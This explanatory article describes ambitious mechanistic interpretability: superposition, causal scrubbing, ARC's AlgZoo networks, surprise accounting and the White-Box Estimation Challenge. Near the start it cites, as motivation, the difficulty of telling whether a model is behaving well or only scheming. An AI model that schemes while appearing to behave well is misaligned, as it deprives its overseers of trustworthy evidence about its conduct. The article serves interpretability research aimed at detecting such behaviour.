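# Can large language models be fully reverse-engineered? Ambitious mechanistic interpretability and the case for starting with small, rigorously checked problems

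## What it would mean to understand a neural network completely

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. A large language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text through billions of arithmetic steps that no programmer wrote. Engineers choose the network's general layout and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers that determine what the network does. Someone with a copy of the model can read all of those numbers and still not know how it arrives at an answer.

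Ambitious mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to close that gap entirely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two reasons for attempting this. First, people often can't tell from a model's outward behaviour which hypothesis about it is correct, for instance whether it is behaving well or only scheming. Second, knowing why a safety method works gives people some warning of when it will stop working, which they don't get from knowing only that it has worked so far. Whether such understanding is possible depends partly on what networks are like inside and partly on what counts as understanding.

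### Parameters, activations and loss

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights and any constants the layers add (biases) are the network's parameters. Training sets the parameters, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes on the way to an output are its activations, which vary with the input.

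A single unit, or neuron, with weights 2 and −4 computes a weighted sum of its two inputs. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 2×3 − 4×1 = 2, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 2×1 − 4×1 = −2. The neuron then applies a non-linear function to the sum, often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The two activations are therefore 2 and 0. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

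Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next in the text. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for a probability of one in a thousand. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this a vast number of times, and nothing in the process favours calculations that a person could follow.

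### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Each layer then adds to the vector at every position in the text. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write it as a sum in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far. An investigator can therefore ask what each component contributed.

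Two kinds of component add to the stream. The first kind, attention heads, move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at others by taking dot products (multiplying matching entries and summing the results). It then converts the scores into proportions that add up to one and adds a blend of the values, weighted by those proportions, to the stream. A head that gives nearly all its weight to one earlier token in effect copies information from that token's position.

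The other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of neurons, applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, and shrinks the result back down before adding it to the stream. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

### A program that never had source code

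Chris Olah, who led much of the early work in this field at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, a long string of machine instructions that a processor can run but a person can hardly read. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, he compares a network's parameters to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor and its activations to the computer's memory. One large difference, which he points out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that ordinary software starts as source code that somebody wrote, whereas training goes straight from an objective to a set of parameters. The aim is therefore to produce something like source code for a network that never had any.

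The comparison with computer programs explains why anyone would look inside a model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens, far too many for anyone to learn what a model does by trying inputs. Programs also have too many possible inputs to try, but a programmer can read the code, which describes the program's behaviour on all of them in a manageable space. A model's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour. Olah concludes that reverse engineering a model should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and that people who hope for a short explanation will probably not get one.

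He also argues that the investigator must first divide the activations into pieces that can be understood separately, much as a reverse engineer divides raw memory into variables. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so it means nothing until somebody knows what the two activations represent. In the same way, a line of code such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for.

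Whether networks allow such a division is an empirical matter. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put forward three claims about it, which they labelled speculative:

- Networks contain features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents as directions among its activations. A direction can be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several.
- Weights join features into circuits, and people can read these circuits as meaningful algorithms.
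- Similar features and circuits recur across different networks. The authors call this universality.

Their evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons respond to curved edges at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. The weights feeding these neurons were laid out in the shape of a curve. The researchers then used this understanding to set weights by hand, and the resulting artificial curve detectors behaved much like the originals. They had less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors in four image networks, and they described this evidence as anecdotal.

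Fully understanding a network requires its activations to divide into meaningful features, which are the variables to name, and the weights between those features to form a readable algorithm. Without that algorithm, we would have only a list of named features. Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, is less essential. Olah and colleagues wrote that its failure would not be "completely fatal". But each network would then have to be studied afresh, and lessons from one model might not apply to the next. Barez and colleagues find reasonable support for a weak version of universality, in which networks converge on similar algorithms, and less for a strong version, in which their internal representations also converge. They also report counterexamples to the idea that every feature is a single direction, and treat it as an approximation that holds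 in some settings.

### Three features in two dimensions

The most persistent obstacle also appeared in InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers inspected it closely and found no quality that the three share. They call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons quickly make circuits hard to interpret, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

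The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies very small networks where superposition can be observed directly. The input x is a list of artificial features, each of which is zero most of the time. The network compresses x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, weighted by feature importance.

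Suppose there are three equally important features and only two dimensions. The best arrangement, if the features are rare enough, is three arrows of length one at 120 degrees to each other. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the stored point with that feature's arrow. An arrow's product with itself is 1, and its product with either of the others is −0.5. With b set to zero this gives:

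| Active features | Stored point | Readout | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly because ReLU removes the two false readings. When two are active, it recovers both at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the stored point is the same as for an empty input.

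How well this scheme works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs that contain at least one feature contain more than one. If each is present in half the inputs, the figure is 57%, and the scheme is useless.

The arithmetic also shows why ReLU is essential. Elhage and colleagues split the loss of a purely linear version into two terms, one for features the network fails to represent and one for interference between features that share space. For three equally important features, dropping one and giving the others a dimension each produces a loss of 1. The triangle represents all three, but its six interference terms of 0.25 each add up to a loss of 1.5. Shortening the arrows can reduce that only to 1, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition. With ReLU and one feature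 active at a time, negative interference adds no loss. The triangle's loss then falls to 0, while dropping a feature still produces a loss of 1.

Trained networks behaved accordingly. Each network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When all the features were usually present in the training inputs, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can fit far more features per dimension, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

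Networks can also compute with features in superposition. In another of the 2022 experiments, networks with 40 neurons learned to approximately compute the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs, with each neuron serving several inputs. But computing with features takes more parameters than storing them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of m log m parameters. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants a complete account, because it means that a network's size limits how many outputs it can compute this way.

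Superposition matters for completeness because claiming that a model will *never* do something requires a list of every feature it represents. If each feature had its own neuron, the list of neurons would be that list. With superposition, listing the neurons is not enough, and Elhage and colleagues use "solving superposition" to mean any method that would produce the list of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare features are the natural candidates for shared storage, and that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

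All this is well established for toy networks but less so for large ones. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can form even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

### Testing an explanation

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents reverse engineering as three steps: dividing a network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating those descriptions. Validation is hard because an explanation can match a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Two programs, for example, can sort a list by different methods and always return the same result. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the computation too. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and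 colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a more complicated system.

The basic tool is ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring what changes. Researchers can remove the parts thought to perform a task, which should hurt performance if those parts are necessary. They can also remove everything else, which should preserve performance if those parts are sufficient. A known weakness of necessity tests is that other components sometimes take over the job of the missing one, so a part that normally matters can look dispensable.

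The effect of removing a part also depends on how it is removed. *Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares three methods. Zero ablation sets the part's activations to 0. Mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs. Resampling ablation replaces them with the activations that the same part produced on another, randomly chosen input. Suppose an attention head adds roughly 10 in some direction on every input, and later layers have come to rely on the 10. Zero ablation breaks those layers, although the head carries no information about the current input. Mean ablation keeps the 10 but removes the normal variation around it. Resampling keeps both and destroys only the connection between the head's output and the current input. Redwood Research prefers resampling because calling a part irrelevant usually means that it carries no information the task needs,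 and resampling tests exactly that.

Causal scrubbing turns this into a test of a whole hypothesis. Redwood illustrates it with a small network that receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C does nothing relevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on (8, 0, 4) should work just as well as its activation on (5, 6, 7), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, and C's from any input. The second and third numbers that feed into A should also be replaceable with random ones. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making every swap the hypothesis permits, all at once. If A treats 5 and 8 differently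 in a way that affects the answer, the loss rises and the hypothesis fails.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test has limits. It checks only whether a hypothesis sorts inputs into the right groups, which some wrong hypotheses also do. A very broad hypothesis also passes easily because it permits few swaps, so a pass is more informative when the hypothesis is more specific. Even so, the test is strict by the field's standards. Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise, so people use weaker ones.

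Prediction is another way to test understanding. Olah and colleagues pointed out that someone who understands a circuit should be able to say beforehand what will happen after a change to its weights. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Achieving some other practical goal is a much easier standard to meet than predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

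### Three meanings of "full understanding"

In the most literal sense, understanding a neural network completely means that a person can hold the whole account of it in mind. A reader who replied to Gao's essay thought this plainly unattainable for a modern AI system, because the system has absorbed more of the world's detail than any human can hold. This seems right for a large language model.

A weaker meaning is that a person can answer any question about the network, given enough time, just as anyone can look up a number in a telephone directory without memorizing it. The same reader doubted that this helps. Directory entries don't affect one another, but to be certain of an answer about a network, one must also rule out structure elsewhere in it that would overturn the answer, and that seems to require a complete account of the network.

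*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives a partial reply. Mathematicians rarely argue from axioms, but they can trace a claim back to them when necessary, and circuits might serve as a similar foundation. Features also seem to come in families, such as neurons for a given token in a given language, so a researcher might understand a family without studying each member. Finally, a complete set of features would let researchers make claims about all of a model's behaviour, though Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative. The disagreement is about whether anyone can obtain such a set and know that it is complete.

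The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses the phrase in a third way. For a network trained to lower a loss, ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate of that loss, deduced from the weights. The understanding is full when the explanation accounts for all of the network's performance. ARC judges this by surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. This is the most exact of the meanings, but it doesn't require that a human can follow the explanation, which could in principle be far too long to read. It also concerns average performance, so a behaviour too rare to move the average may hardly register, whereas the safety claims that interest Olah, such as that a model will never lie, are about the worst case.

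Researchers disagree about whether full understanding of large models is worth pursuing. Gao favours trying even though it may prove impossible, while others prefer partial understanding that helps with a particular task. ARC advises starting with small models, arguing that researchers probably won't fully understand a model with billions of parameters until they can easily do so for one with a few hundred.

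## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC's researchers have worked longest on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They think they fully understand the 10-parameter network and more or less understand a 32-parameter one. They have so far failed to understand the next one they studied closely, which has 432 parameters, although large language models do the same task easily.

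### Reading a list one number at a time

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Between steps they keep a short list of activations, the hidden state h, which starts at zero. For a list of n numbers, x₀ to xₙ₋₁, the equations are:

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(A hₜ + b xₜ)

logits = C hₙ

Here b brings in the new number, A carries the old state forward, and C turns the final state into n scores, called logits, one for each position in the list. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit. If the hidden state has d entries, b holds d weights, A holds d² and C holds n × d. The network has no biases, so these are all its parameters. ARC measures accuracy on numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

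| Hidden entries | List length | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% |

After studying the trained 10-parameter network, ARC wrote down a version by hand that never makes a mistake. It has b = (1, −1). The rows of A are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of C are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Given the list (3, 1), it works as follows:

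1. The first number contributes 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3), and ReLU turns this into the hidden state (3, 0).
2. A turns (3, 0) into (−3, 3). The second number adds (1, −1), which gives (−2, 2), and ReLU turns this into (0, 2).
3. C turns (0, 2) into the logits (−2, 2). The second logit is higher, so the network picks the second position, where the 1 is.

Repeating the same steps with variables shows why the method always works. After step 1, one entry of the state holds the positive part of x₀ and the other holds the negative part. A recombines them into (−x₀, x₀), and adding the second number gives (x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁). ReLU sets whichever entry is negative to zero, and C restores it, so the logits are exactly x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so subtracting one from the other is enough to find it.

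### The trained version and its one error in 13,000

Training produced less tidy weights than the hand-built ones. ARC rescaled the hidden neurons so that b became (1, −1), which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The remaining weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes.

Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as the same ReLUs pass their inputs through, the network computes a weighted sum of x₀ and x₁ for each logit. The plane of possible inputs (x₀, x₁) therefore divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the second logit minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network is right whenever this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

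Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, so for them it's enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. The other two contain the line, and the network can only be right on both sides of it if a₀ and a₁ are equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the boundary where the network switches its answer is slightly tilted. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges, so the regions where the network is wrong cover 1/2,048 of a radian in total, or about one part in 13,000 of a full circle. Normally distributed inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so this fraction is also the error rate, and it is very close to the rate ARC measured.

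### Two ways to grade an explanation

That calculation is a mechanistic estimate because it didn't involve scoring the network on a sample of lists. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. The rule also applies to parts of a network, so seeing two neurons' activations rise together in a hundred samples doesn't justify treating the neurons as correlated in general.

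An example in the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict this is. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a crude argument from its structure gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. An estimator then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has checked only those hundred inputs and has no structural basis for extending the result to the others. It may answer 1 only if given an explanation of why the output is always 1.

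ARC grades such estimates in two ways. One compares their squared error with that of random sampling, and a mechanistic method matches sampling if it does at least as well with the same amount of arithmetic. Estimating a network's accuracy p from the fraction of correct answers on N random lists gives an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For the 432-parameter network, an estimate from 10,000 lists would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. Because a single estimate could be close by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many noisy copies. The 10-parameter analysis easily matches sampling, since it took a handful of operations to reach a precision that would have needed tens of thousands of samples.

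The other is surprise accounting, which is ARC's test for full understanding. An event with a probability of one in 2ᵏ carries k bits of surprise. Someone with no explanation, who expects the network to answer by coin flip, incurs about 1,000 bits when it gets 1,000 answers right. An explanation should reduce that, but its own steps may contain coincidences, and ARC counts those too. ARC's bill for the 10-parameter network runs as follows:

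| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 entries of A is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four wedges | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹, in two wedges | 22 |
| What remains surprising after the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it. Training is a kind of search, and picking one candidate out of 2⁴⁰ accounts for 40 bits of apparent luck. For this network, ARC says the two numbers plausibly match, since training probably had to push a₀ and a₁ together. ARC has not measured the optimization separately, so even the simplest network in the collection meets the standard only by ARC's judgement.

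### Why checking every region stops working

The 10-parameter analysis was close to brute force, since it went through the linear regions more or less one at a time. That is manageable with six regions, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, and each extra number in the list makes a recurrent network deeper. In the 432-parameter network, each of 16 neurons is either on or off at each of 10 steps, which gives 160 on-or-off states per list. These could combine into 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable patterns, though far fewer can occur.

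Such a catalogue would fail both of ARC's tests. It would take far longer than sampling, and it would accumulate too much surprise. The size of the weights limits how much optimization could have gone into choosing them. At 32 bits per weight, 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, so an explanation with even one bit of surprise per region would exceed the limit at region 13,825. A list that long would record each region as a coincidence without explaining why they all work out.

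Even at 32 parameters, ARC was unwilling to rely on brute force alone. It found approximate symmetries in the weights that let one check replace several, and produced two estimates of the accuracy that use different symmetries and require different amounts of computation. This approach is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less amounts to full understanding, but calls that "less clear" than for the smaller network. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved network by hand that is 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

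### Running maximums in the 432-parameter network

For the 432-parameter network ARC looked for features in the hidden state instead. Neurons 2 and 4 form an almost isolated pair. With the weights rounded, neuron 2's new value is the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4's new value is ReLU(x minus that sum), where x is the number just read. Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair: neuron 6 computes ReLU(old neuron 2 − x) and neuron 7 computes ReLU(old neuron 2 + old neuron 4 − x). On the list 2, 3, 1 the rounded circuit gives:

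| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neurons 2 + 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Neurons 2 and 4 always add up to the running maximum (or to zero, if every number so far is negative). Neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number, which at the end is 3 − 1 = 2. Neuron 6 holds the maximum of the list without the second-most-recent number, again minus the latest number, which here is 2 − 1 = 1. Neuron 1 follows the same pattern but leaves out the third-most-recent number. These leave-one-out maximums are useful for the task because leaving out the largest number reduces the maximum to the second-largest value, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

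ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. This shows that the task can be done by an algorithm that people can understand, but the trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it must work at least partly differently. ARC has found no match between most of the trained neurons and the hand-built ones, and most of the 11 neurons it couldn't explain are densely connected to one another. Its descriptions of the other five are approximate, with larger errors for the more complicated neurons.

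This is much more than most interpretability work could establish about any 16 neurons in a large model, but ARC doesn't count it as an explanation. The network is wrong on 4.7% of lists. Deducing that figure requires knowing how all 16 neurons combine in the final scores, and how often small deviations from the feature descriptions give a wrong answer the highest score. Even an accurate list of features provides neither. ARC expects that an adequate estimate would have to combine feature analysis with the symmetry-based checking that worked on the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand.

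### The open challenge

ARC ended its account of AlgZoo with a challenge to design a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as well as random sampling does with the same compute. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, although matching random sampling is the easier of its two standards.

Several readers discussed the network in the comments. One found that the values passed on by neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992, though nearer 0.95 on some subsets). The weighting depends on how long ago the largest number appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, and hadn't looked at the other neurons.

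Another reader explained more of how the network produces its output. As the network reads the list, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position in the list. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes lists where the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists where it comes after. This reader also found that disabling almost any neuron hurt accuracy badly, so no part of the network can be ignored as idle.

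Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, since the correlations would have to be derived from the weights, not just observed. The reader answered with a version that fixes each ReLU on or off according to the positions of the two largest numbers, which reduces the later steps to ordinary matrix multiplication. This describes the network well but is still not a deduction of its accuracy. In a later comment, apparently about these networks, Hilton called the progress in the replies "fairly marginal" and said they were not much closer to meeting the challenge. He recalled no other work on the models in the previous six months. Nobody seems to have published a solution by early December 2026.

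### Must there be an explanation to find?

The 432-parameter network may have no explanation better than a long list of cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) bases its research on the belief that this can't happen. It took the idea from a paper in which Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, asks why mathematicians sometimes believe statements that nobody has proved. One answer is that they don't expect an outrageous coincidence to occur without a reason. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture applies the same expectation to computation.

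The formal version concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs share an output. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a one in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. About 2ⁿ such cases are expected, so a circuit with none is extraordinary. ARC conjectures that a single fast checking procedure can recognize every such circuit when given a suitable short piece of advice, which serves as the explanation, and that it would reject 99% of random circuits whatever advice it was given.

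The matching sampling principle applies the same thought to averages. Roughly, it states that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the parameters has an explanation not much longer than the parameters themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

- the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve
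- the estimator is mechanistic

This version would allow an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC's actual version splits the input in two and requires estimates that are good on average over random values of the first part. That part has far too many possible values for an explanation to list the answer for each.

ARC uses an example to illustrate why deduction should keep up with sampling. A circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its structure suggests an average output of 0.5, but the real average is 0.49, a gap that about 10,000 samples would reveal. If the gap is too large to be chance, something must cause it. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs and so become correlated, which an explanation can include. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason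 for that 49%, but the explanation can include which bits matter, and the estimator can then check the combinations directly.

When a network has more structure, deduction could do far better than sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates. ARC cares about the principle because it hopes to estimate the probability of disasters that no test would find.

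If the principle is true, every network, including a large language model, has an explanation good enough for deduction to match sampling. That meets only the easier of ARC's two standards, so it doesn't guarantee full understanding. An explanation can also exist without anyone being able to find it, so ARC proposes a second version of the principle, in which finding the explanation takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. These explanations are meant for an algorithm, and ARC expects that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The principle is unproved, and Hilton describes the evidence for it as mainly examples where it seems to hold, a lack of compelling counterexamples and some philosophical reasoning.

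ARC had hoped that a stronger conjecture was true, namely that a mechanistic estimator could always keep a measure called cumulative squared error finite. It would then always do strictly better than sampling by this measure. Sampling's cumulative error is infinite because its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean, a computer proof checker. The counterexample disproves one formal version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false.

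The strict advantage over sampling would have given ARC a formal substitute for the undefined word "mechanistic", and that hope is now mostly gone. The matching sampling principle still stands, because it only requires mechanistic methods to match sampling, not beat it, though Hilton and colleagues say the result slightly lowers their confidence in it. They consider the person-year they spent on the problem a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon become good at formal problems of this kind.

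### Starting from networks nobody has trained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is betting that it can first find good estimates for networks with random weights and then work out how to adapt those estimates at each step of training (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares this approach to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. Hilton expects the inductive step to be much harder.

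The problem is to estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights when its inputs are standard normal. This is easy for a single ReLU neuron, because the average can be calculated from the weights without running the neuron. If the weights are 2 and −4, the weighted sum of the inputs is normal with mean 0 and variance 2² + 4² = 20, so its standard deviation is about 4.47. The average after applying ReLU is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 1.78.

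Later layers are harder, because ReLU outputs aren't normally distributed and depend on one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of cumulant propagation, which tracks the averages and covariances of the activations from layer to layer, along with some higher-order terms that measure how far their distribution is from normal. The method is more accurate in wider networks, because a sum of many small contributions is closer to normal, but it gets less accurate with depth as errors carry over from each layer to the next.

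For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling to tolerance ε takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new method takes time proportional to n/ε². Hilton reports that at width 256 with four hidden layers, the new method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Its probability estimates were also sometimes within 30% of the correct value for events 100 times rarer than sampling could usefully detect with similar compute. These are the clearest successes for mechanistic estimation so far. But random networks are untrained, so these results don't address the problem that stopped ARC at 432 parameters, which is accounting for the structure that training creates.

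### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, opened this problem to the public. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and returns its neurons' average activations. The score, where lower is better, is the squared error on the last layer multiplied by the fraction of the compute budget used. That fraction has a lower limit so that inaccurate programs can't dominate by using very little compute. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

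A warm-up round used 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best entries there appeared to be variants of ARC's own cumulant method, combined with trained networks that took its estimates as inputs. ARC then made the networks four times as deep. The sizes and budgets of the two main phases come from AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
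| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Parameters | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Arithmetic operations per network | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Time limit per network | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

At 32 layers, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd. Many of them replace random inputs with a fixed set spread very evenly in all directions, so that fewer samples are wasted on near-duplicates. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used such a set, chosen without using the network's weights, and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

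The fullest picture of the field comes from another contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, who surveyed the write-ups with the help of a language model. The public scores, in units of 10⁻⁷, include these:

| Entry | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ednacob (method unpublished) | 0.18 | 35 times better |
| Team Puffi, evenly spread inputs with a mechanistic correction | 0.91 | 7 times better |
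| skye_nygaard, evenly spread inputs | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| Plain random sampling | 6.47 | |
| Team Puffi, no sampling | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |
| keenanpepper, trained estimator with no sampling | 19.5 | 3 times worse |

Contestants could cut their Phase 1 scores by up to a factor of ten by leaving part of the budget unused. Before that reduction, keenanpepper's error was 150 on this scale. Two entries far ahead of all of these disappeared from the public board in a final rescoring, with no technical explanation of how they had worked. Another contestant admitted that one of his scores depended on a bug in the software that counts arithmetic, and the Phase 2 rules then banned any computation outside that software.

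Mechanistic methods were useful in Phase 1 mostly for correcting estimates made by sampling. Team Puffi's hybrid entry estimated the activations at layer 9 by deduction, compared them with the sampled ones, and used the difference to correct the final answer, which cut the error by 17.6%. The team's sampling-free method is more interesting for ARC's purposes. It reduced the error at layer 32 by 77% compared with the third-order version of ARC's method, but was still much less accurate than sampling.

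The result counts somewhat against ARC's expectation. jamesrahenry also compared a mechanistic baseline with plain sampling on networks of many shapes. With 12 layers, the mechanistic method did better at every width. The depth at which sampling overtook it rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to 48 or more at width 1,024, and at Phase 1's dimensions the two were about even. The contest therefore took place near the point where this kind of method stops outperforming plain sampling. One argument in ARC's favour is that clever sampling succeeds by exploiting structure in the function it averages, and a mechanistic method could in principle exploit the same structure, though nobody has yet shown how to do that at 32 layers.

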